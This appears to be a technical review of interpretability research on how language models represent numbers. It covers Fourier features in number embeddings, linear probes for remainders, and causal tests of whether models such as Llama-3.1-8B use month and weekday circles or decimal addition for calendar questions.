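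Embeddings can pick up this pattern because a language model has to give common tokens higher scores than rare ones. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained, the same vectors serve as input embeddings and output weights, so a number's frequency can affect its embedding directly. But frequency carries little information about remainders. Numbers ending in 3 are about as far from round as numbers ending in 7, so a model that had learned only frequencies could hardly distinguish the two groups.

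### Why a spike is not enough

A mod-T probe is a linear classifier that predicts a number's remainder on division by T from the number's embedding. Researchers train it on some numbers, labeled with their remainders, and test it on others. For T = 10, the ten classes are the possible last digits.

Fu and colleagues relate this probe to the spectrum through the average embedding of each class. Let Φ be the total power of the waves with periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on, down to T/(T − 1), and let N be the number of embeddings, which has to be a multiple of T. Then

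average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average = Φ/N.

If Φ is zero, all ten class averages coincide, and a linear probe can't classify every number correctly. A probe that did would put every member of a class on the correct side of its boundaries, so the class average would be on the correct side too. The same point can't be assigned to ten different classes, so a spike is necessary for perfect linear classification.

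Their theorem makes the stronger claim that without this power, no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of probes that compare class averages, but not of every linear probe. For example, we could embed the numbers 0 to 5 as −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 and 0. The embeddings of the even numbers and of the odd numbers both average zero, yet the rule "even if below −0.5" classifies five of the six numbers correctly.

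The theorem also states that a spike of any size can coexist with a probe that does barely better than guessing. To show this, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T. For T = 10, the number 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. They then place every number on a single line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the number 347 is at 7.034, and all the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1. The ten classes each form a separate cluster, and a probe can classify every number perfectly.

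If B = 5, then 347 and 352 are both at 177. On a line, a linear probe can give each class only one unbroken stretch, but every long stretch now contains all ten last digits in nearly equal numbers. No linear probe can therefore get more than 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, compared with 100 for guessing.

Changing B does not affect Φ, because the term Bm has the same average for every last digit. The spike also remains visible. With B = 5, the wave of period 10 is still about twice as tall as those at neighbouring frequencies.

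The probe fails because both terms lie along the same line. In a real embedding they could point in different directions, and a probe could then read the remainder along a direction in which m has no effect. A spectrum can't distinguish these cases because it sums power over all dimensions. If two dimensions contained a clean sine and cosine of period 10, the last digits would lie at ten separate points on a circle, and the probe would work.

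### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and changed one property of the text or its presentation at a time. They measured the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100% is perfect:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

The table gives κ for the last digit (T = 10) and the accuracy that it corresponds to.

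| Training condition | κ (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Separate windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 | 50.5 |
| Separate windows of two tokens | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| Numbers resampled independently | about 0 | about 10 |

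The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same in every row.

The last condition replaced each number in the text with one drawn at random from the overall distribution of number frequencies. This removed any association between a number and the surrounding text but kept round numbers as common as before. The model still developed the spikes, but a probe could not read a number's last digit from its embedding. Token frequency is therefore a separate source of Fourier spikes, alongside co-occurrence and group operations.

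For the one-number condition, Fu and colleagues left the text unchanged but divided it into segments with one number token each, and the model could not use context from other segments. Its context never contained two number tokens, so it could not have learned from sums written in digits. The probe still got about half of the last digits right. This information must come from the words around a number, much as the order of the months comes from seasonal words in the word embeddings of Karkada and colleagues.

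To test the opposite case, the words were kept in place and the numbers were replaced with numbers from other documents, in their original order. This preserved sequences such as "1, 2, 3" but broke the connection between a number and its surroundings. The lower κ suggests that this connection matters more than the sequences, but the sequences still help.

The experiment doesn't show how much the arithmetic in ordinary text contributes to the rise from 45.0 to 85.4 that comes from letting the model see numbers together. Numbers also appear together in lists, dates, prices and page ranges, and a number with more than three digits consists of several number tokens. The experiment did not separate these cases from sums.

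A model trained on windows of two tokens can learn only which token follows which, yet it still reached a κ of 40.3. Simple pair statistics therefore contain much information about last digits. Two older methods that compress such statistics, word2vec and a factorised table of positive PMI scores, reached only 29.3 and 27.1 on the same text. The theory of word embeddings may explain why these features exist without explaining how clearly a transformer separates them.

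The results also depend on T. With the original text, κ was 96.1 for T = 2 and 63.5 for T = 5, but near zero for T = 3, 7 and 9. The probe did worse at T = 5 than at T = 10, even though the last digit determines the remainder on division by 5. At T = 5, the probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same class, and these lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 10. A linear classifier can't group opposite points without including others, so it also needs a clear wave of period 5.

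Larger models have separable remainders that decimal roundness can't explain. Fu and colleagues found that κ for T = 7 was below zero in GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, κ was 84.4 for T = 7 and 92.0 for T = 9. Multiples of seven aren't especially common in text, so DeepSeek-V3 must have learned these remainders from something else, possibly calculations. The experiments on small models don't identify the source, because those models never learned the remainders.

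### The same text, different networks

Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same text to test whether the text alone determines the embeddings. If it did, every network would learn the same ones. They also compared two optimisers, which are rules for updating a network's weights during training.

| Network | κ at T = 10 with Muon (%) | κ at T = 10 with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
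| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks, and the LSTM is an older one. The LSTM's spikes were at least as prominent as the transformer's, but the probe detected almost nothing. Reducing it from twelve layers to four made no difference.

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied far more in some directions than in others. Fisher's discriminant accounts for this by finding the direction with the highest ratio of variation between last-digit classes to variation within them. This ratio was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the token frequencies, so the model may have learned little else about the numbers.

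When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the LSTM reached a κ of 39 at T = 10 and 85 at T = 2. The text therefore contained the information, but the original LSTM did not encode it in a separable form in its embeddings. This complicates the co-occurrence explanation. Word statistics can show what a network could learn, but its architecture and optimiser affect how much of it ends up in the embeddings.

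### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on addition. The outcome depended on how the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, handled the numbers.

One set of models added numbers of up to nine digits, with each token holding up to three digits. To calculate 456,789 + 321,654, the model has to produce the tokens 778 and 443. The last token comes from 789 + 654 = 1,443, which leaves 443 after removing 1,000 and carrying 1. The next comes from 456 + 321 + 1 = 778. In general, each token of the answer is

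cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where γᵢ is the carry, either 0 or 1. Ordinary addition has become addition on a cycle of 1,000 numbers, with a small correction. The models developed sharp spikes and nearly perfect probes for T = 2, 5 and 10, and the two optimisers gave almost identical results.

These embeddings support the group-operation explanation, since the numbers had no words around them and there was no preference for round ones. Fu and colleagues argue that a network that must distinguish remainders modulo 1,000 will also develop power at the periods that divide 1,000. This doesn't follow from the modulus alone, because a single circle of period 1,000 gives every number its own position and has no power at period 10 or any of its harmonics.

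Experiments with other number bases show the same gap. Models that added in base 15 learned separable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but models that added in base 16 learned neither regular spikes nor separable remainders. If divisibility were enough, the base-16 models should have learned at least a feature for odd and even numbers, since 2 divides every power of 16. Fu and colleagues suggest that the base has to split into factors with no common divisor, as 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5 do and 16 does not, but they have not derived this from the training process.

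Another set of models added numbers below 1,000 whose sums were also below 1,000, so that every number was a single token. Because no sum wrapped round, the same examples would be correct for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so they don't favour any particular modulus. They also don't form a complete group table, because 0 appears with every other number while 999 appears only with 0.

The results varied from run to run. With Muon, the embeddings had peaks at periods unrelated to 10, and the probes were near chance. With AdamW, the model grokked with one random seed but never answered new sums correctly with another. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token sums. The model got 94.4% of the test sums right without developing Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

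Nine-digit sums differ from three-digit sums in more than their tokens, so Fu and colleagues also changed only the tokeniser on a single task, six-digit addition. Tokens of up to three digits produced the spikes and separable remainders, while tokens of up to six digits produced neither. Token frequency still confounds this comparison, because there are about a million numbers with up to six digits, and when each has its own token, each token appears much less often in training.

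The agreement between optimisers on nine-digit sums affects how we should interpret agreement between language models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies for numbers in all of them. In networks trained on addition modulo a prime, the frequencies vary with the seed. But models trained only on multi-token addition agree with one another, and so do models that learn little more than how common each number is. The agreement between language models could therefore come from shared word statistics, from multi-token addition, or from how common each number is.

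### Spectra, probes and use

Fu and colleagues conclude that spikes are weak evidence about what a model has learned, and that researchers have often treated them as stronger evidence. The criticism applies partly to their own work, since all four researchers who wrote the 2024 paper also worked on the 2026 one. It is justified when a claim depends on a spectrum alone, but several of the earlier studies also intervened in the models. Nanda and colleagues, for example, deleted frequencies from their modular-addition transformer.

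Zhou and colleagues removed groups of waves from the outputs of GPT-2-XL's layers while the model added numbers. In the table, "short" means a period of about ten or less. The unaltered model got 99.7% of the sums right.

| Waves removed | From attention and neuron layers | From attention only | From neuron layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Short periods | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

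The drop to 27.1% is limited evidence that the model calculates remainders, because any method that gives 108 a much higher score than 107 and 109 produces scores with short-period waves, whether or not it calculates remainders. The pattern of errors is better evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the neuron layers, the answers were wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When they removed the short waves from attention, the answers were wrong by less than 6. The model therefore works out the last digit at least partly separately from the size of the answer.

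GPT-2-small, trained from scratch on the same sums, got 54% of the test sums right. When trained with fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model, it got 100% right with each of five random seeds. Pretraining on text had clearly put something useful for addition into the embeddings. But the experiment replaced whole embeddings, so it doesn't show that the Fourier features were the useful part.

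Fu and colleagues' probes of published models support the earlier account of GPT-2-XL. The model's κ was 99.8 at T = 2, 98.4 at T = 5 and 99.4 at T = 10, so its remainders were separable as well as periodic. The conclusion that GPT-2-XL had useful information about remainders was correct, although the spikes alone didn't justify it.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the representations of numbers in three mid-sized language models as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Deleting the helix's dimensions at a layer hurt addition about as much as deleting everything at that layer. This is strong evidence that the models use those dimensions to add, but weaker evidence that they use each circle, because the deletion removed the line and all the circles together.

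Other researchers have tried to improve the waves instead of deleting them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) whose embeddings in a small Llama 3 model didn't fit the wave pattern of the rest. Adjusting these embeddings to fit reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues took problems a model had got wrong and pushed its internal state towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. They had to know the correct answer in advance, and they used whichever strength of push worked best in each case. The results therefore show that later layers can use the pattern, but not how often the model relies on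 it.

A model can do arithmetic well without wave-like number embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B showed little of the wave pattern, and the researchers' wave-based probe did poorly on these embeddings. The model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It might form waves in later layers or add in another way.

Separability has the same limitation as a spike, because a probe shows what information a researcher can extract from an embedding but not whether the model uses it. Fu and colleagues found that a model pretrained on the original text learned long addition faster than one pretrained on resampled numbers. But resampling also prevented the second model from learning how numbers relate to words and to each other, so the separable remainders may not have caused the difference.

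*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a probe could read waves of period 10 from the representation of a count in several recent models, but found no evidence that the models used these waves to produce the count. If they had, rotating the waves by the angle for three more items should have raised the answer by three. The rotations changed at most 6 of 180 answers in any model, never to the number that matched the rotation, and did no better than rotating a random plane. For addition, the deletions by Kantamneni and Tegmark indicated that models do use Fourier features, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses its decimal features even for questions about months. A model may therefore use a Fourier feature for some tasks and not others, even when a probe can read the feature in both cases.

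## Causal tests of whether language models compute with month and weekday circles

If a language model computes with its circle of months or weekdays, changing the circle should change its answers. Researchers have tested this with questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", which a model could answer by moving two steps around the circle of weekdays. But it could also use the circle only to identify Monday and then find the answer another way.

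### Moving Monday on the circle

Engels and colleagues released their study of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in May 2024. As far as they knew, nobody had previously shown that a language model uses a circular representation of a concept. All three models are much weaker than today's leading models.

Engels and colleagues found the circles without searching for months or weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked at the shape that the model's states formed within each group. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They inspected about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, and the only clear circles were the days and the months. In Mistral's circle of months, "winter"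 lies between December and January.

The tests of whether the models use the circles relied on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125.

They then took the model's state at the word "Monday" and fitted a plane in which the seven days lay on a circle. They replaced Monday's point in this plane with the point for another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the state to its average over all the questions. The answer to "two days from Monday" should then change from Wednesday to Saturday.

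In the early layers, this edit changed the answers' scores almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new weekday answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average, which makes it about 13 times as probable. With the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which was found without these questions, the difference was 2.01, which makes the new answer about 7 times as probable. These averages don't show how many individual answers changed.

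Engels and colleagues also tested points off the circle in Mistral 7B, from the centre out to twice the radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, so the model uses the angle to determine which day the question starts from.

However, the edits can't show whether the model rotates the circle, because moving Monday to Thursday should move the answer by three days whether or not it does.

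Engels and colleagues found one hint of rotation, at layer 25 of Mistral 7B. When they subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days to add, what remained formed a circle of answers. They suggested that the model might be using the Clock or Pizza procedure, but a model that found the answer in another way could also represent it on a circle.

### The number helix

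Language models may add ordinary numbers by a method like the Clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examines this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The paper starts from the number helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum and replaced its state for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer for the new number by 7.21. Copying the whole state from a sum with that number raised it by 8.34, and copying nine principal components raised it by 6.13. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses to add. It did worse than the principal components on some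 other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the states probably contain further structure.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices, but they suspected that the neurons multiply sines and cosines, as in the Clock. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

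### Exchanging states between questions

The evidence that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by decimal addition comes from experiments Feucht and colleagues released in May 2026. They mainly used interchange interventions, which copy part of a model's internal state from one question into another.

We can run the model on "six months after October" and record the part of its state that we think represents the starting month. We then run it on "two months after April" and overwrite the same part with the recorded values. If that part does represent the starting month, the model should answer December instead of June, because we have changed the starting month to October but kept the offset of two months.

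Feucht and colleagues located these parts by training a search procedure while keeping the model fixed. For months, the procedure selected eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space for each quantity. They tested the exchanges on pairs of questions that they had not used in the search. Just before the neurons of layer 18, exchanging the starting month gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, and exchanging the offset did so 97.5% of the time. After those neurons, exchanging the starting month mostly failed, while exchanging the result of the calculation worked 85% of the time. Exchanges for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums followed a similar pattern, so layer 18 appears to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

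A search like this can find directions that produce the desired answer even if the model does not normally use them. Feucht and colleagues trained each search on a single task, so exchanges between different tasks are a stricter test.

### Six months after August

For "six months after August", the model may compute 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 and convert 14 to February in later layers. If so, copying the layer 18 state into a run on an ordinary addition prompt should make the model answer 14.

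Feucht and colleagues first copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into month questions. The model should then answer February, regardless of the month and offset in the question. Copying states this way produced the predicted month about as often as the unaltered model answers month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, it produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues also copied states from month questions into ordinary sums. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of these trials and never answered with a month. This count includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because those questions never require it.

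The exchanges also show that the model has separate states at layer 18 for "one month after August" and "thirteen months after August", although both end in September. When copied into a sum, the first state produces 9 and the second produces 21, whereas rotation around a twelve-month circle would give the same result for both.

The timing of the answer's circle supports the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of starting months at the month's own token throughout the network. At the last token, where the model calculates the answer, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the sum.

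### Steering with decimal waves

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the Fourier features of ordinary sums also affect calendar answers. They trained probes to read the sine and cosine of a sum at different periods, using only prompts such as "8 + 5 =". The clearest periods included 2, 5, 10 and 20.

For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, which corresponds to July. The waves at layer 18 were changed to those for 6, which should make the model answer June instead. On average across all the month questions, the probability moved to the intended month.

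This is weaker evidence than the exchanges because Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and the method did not work consistently. It largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most target months on "seven months after January".

The model also needs more than the last digit of the sum, because sums of 4, 14 and 24 stand for April, February and December. A wave of period 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24, but separating 4 from 24 requires a longer period. For months, the experiment therefore changed waves of periods 20 and 50 as well as 2, 5 and 10.

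### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, whose outputs strongly affect the part of the state that represents the sum. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The table gives the model's accuracy with these neurons set to zero and with all the other neurons in the layer set to zero. The results for the calendar tasks cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

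| Task | Unaltered | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

A set of neurons chosen for its role in ordinary addition is therefore important for calendar questions too. Accuracy stays above chance without these neurons, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

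These neurons are a possible answer to the question Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies two quantities that it calculates from its input. In calendar questions, 17 of the 28 neurons calculate one quantity mainly from the starting item and the other mainly from the offset. For example, one quantity may be large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product helps identify sums that also leave a remainder of 1. The Clock's formula requires products of this kind, although in ordinary sums all 28 neurons mix the two inputs more thoroughly.

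The two neurons with period 2 make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, some of the probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity.

### From 14 to February

It is less clear how Llama-3.1-8B turns 14 into February. The model could divide by 12 using a general method for finding remainders, but it does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, and better on the equivalent calendar questions. Engels and colleagues had found the same contrast in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models may simply handle the notation badly, but the results suggest that they don't rely on a general method to answer the calendar questions. Llama-3.1-8B might instead have learned which month each sum corresponds to. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate this step.

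Weekdays are harder to interpret because they have no standard numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied states from weekday questions into sums, the results fitted Monday = 5 better than Monday = 1. For steering, the best numbering had Saturday = 0, which makes Monday 2. The two numberings can agree if the model ignores the tens digit, because counting on from Monday = 5 makes the next Saturday 10 and the next Monday 12. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but they do not claim to understand how it numbers the days.

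### Reading the circle without rotating it

The two studies are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the starting month and then adds in decimal. In "six months after August", moving August to March on the circle would change the sum from 6 + 8 to 6 + 3, and the answer from February to September. Rotation would also give September.

Several results support this reading. The edits stop working at about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting item to the last token. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B combines the inputs at that token in layer 18. They also found the circle of starting months in this model, which adds in decimal, so the circle and decimal addition can coexist.

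The evidence is still indirect because the studies edited different models. A more direct test would move August to March on the circle in Llama-3.1-8B and copy the state from layer 18 into an ordinary sum. If the model reads the month from the circle before adding, the result should be 9 instead of 14.

We also don't know how much the models normally depend on the circle. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the state with an average, so their edits show that the circle is enough to identify the starting item. An unaltered model might also store the month's number elsewhere. Neither study traced how August's position on the circle leads to the number 8.

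Mistral 7B may not use the same method as Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's errors all come from sums above 12, but in the individual answers that Engels and colleagues list, Mistral 7B got 6 of the 66 questions with sums up to 12 wrong, and 13 of the 78 with larger sums. In 17 of these 19 errors, the answer was one month too early, which could result from a slightly wrong sum or a slightly wrong rotation. The two studies also worded their questions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

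### The circle of answers

The circle that appears after the addition can still affect the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) grouped calendar questions by their correct answer and averaged Llama-3.1-8B's layer 28 states within each group. They fitted a curve through the averages and moved the model's state along it in small steps.

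As the state moved along the circle from one weekday towards another, the most probable answer passed through the days in between. When the state moved in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more probable than any day. The shape of the late circle therefore affects the output. But the model has already calculated the sum by layer 28, so this experiment doesn't show that it used rotation to calculate it.

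Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth change depends on editing the model close to its output. When they moved the weekday's own representation around its ring at layer 2, the output changed in steps, with little change near each of the seven days and rapid change between them. The regions where small edits had little effect extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that the angle matters more than the distance from the centre.

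Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Monday towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of about the same size.

Another test used prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". The model's state mostly moved towards the centre of the ring, rather than along it from Monday towards Tuesday, as would be expected if positions between the days represented uncertainty. Its average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller when the prompt gave both days equal weight than when it named one day with certainty.

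These results make it less likely that the model can rotate its weekday representation to any angle on the circle. They don't rule out rotation, because adding whole days would need only seven positions.

### Use and origin

Causal tests can show what a trained model uses, but not why training produced it. The edits by Engels and colleagues would work just as well on a circle that came from co-occurrence statistics. An unused circle could have come from those statistics, or from a calculation that the model used earlier in training and later replaced.

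The decimal method weakens the idea that Llama-3.1-8B's circle of months formed because the model needed to rotate it. Calendar questions could still have shaped the circle in another way, for example by training the later layers to turn sums into months.

Models can develop decimal waves from ordinary text as well as from addition problems, so Llama-3.1-8B's use of these waves does not show where they came from.

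### Other models and questions

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and three cyclic concepts: months, weekdays and hours. All their questions asked the model to count forwards. They did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?" or "how many months is it from July to September?", which a model might answer in another way.

They caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. Gupta and colleagues' October 2026 study included Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL but tested how these models represent weekdays, not how they add. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments on calendar questions again used Llama-3.1-8B.

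Even related models can represent sums differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines a Llama-3.2-1B model given extra training on arithmetic. A probe could recover the last digit of each number being added, but almost nothing about the last digit of the sum. A model that represents numbers with decimal waves therefore may not build such waves for their sum.

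Larger models might answer calendar questions in other ways. Fu and colleagues could read remainders on division by 7 from DeepSeek-V3's number embeddings, for example, so the model could perhaps add weekdays modulo 7 without first computing a decimal sum. Copying its states from weekday questions into ordinary sums would help show whether it does. With the decimal method, "one day after Monday" and "eight days after Monday" should produce numbers that differ by seven, whereas direct addition modulo 7 should give the same result for both.
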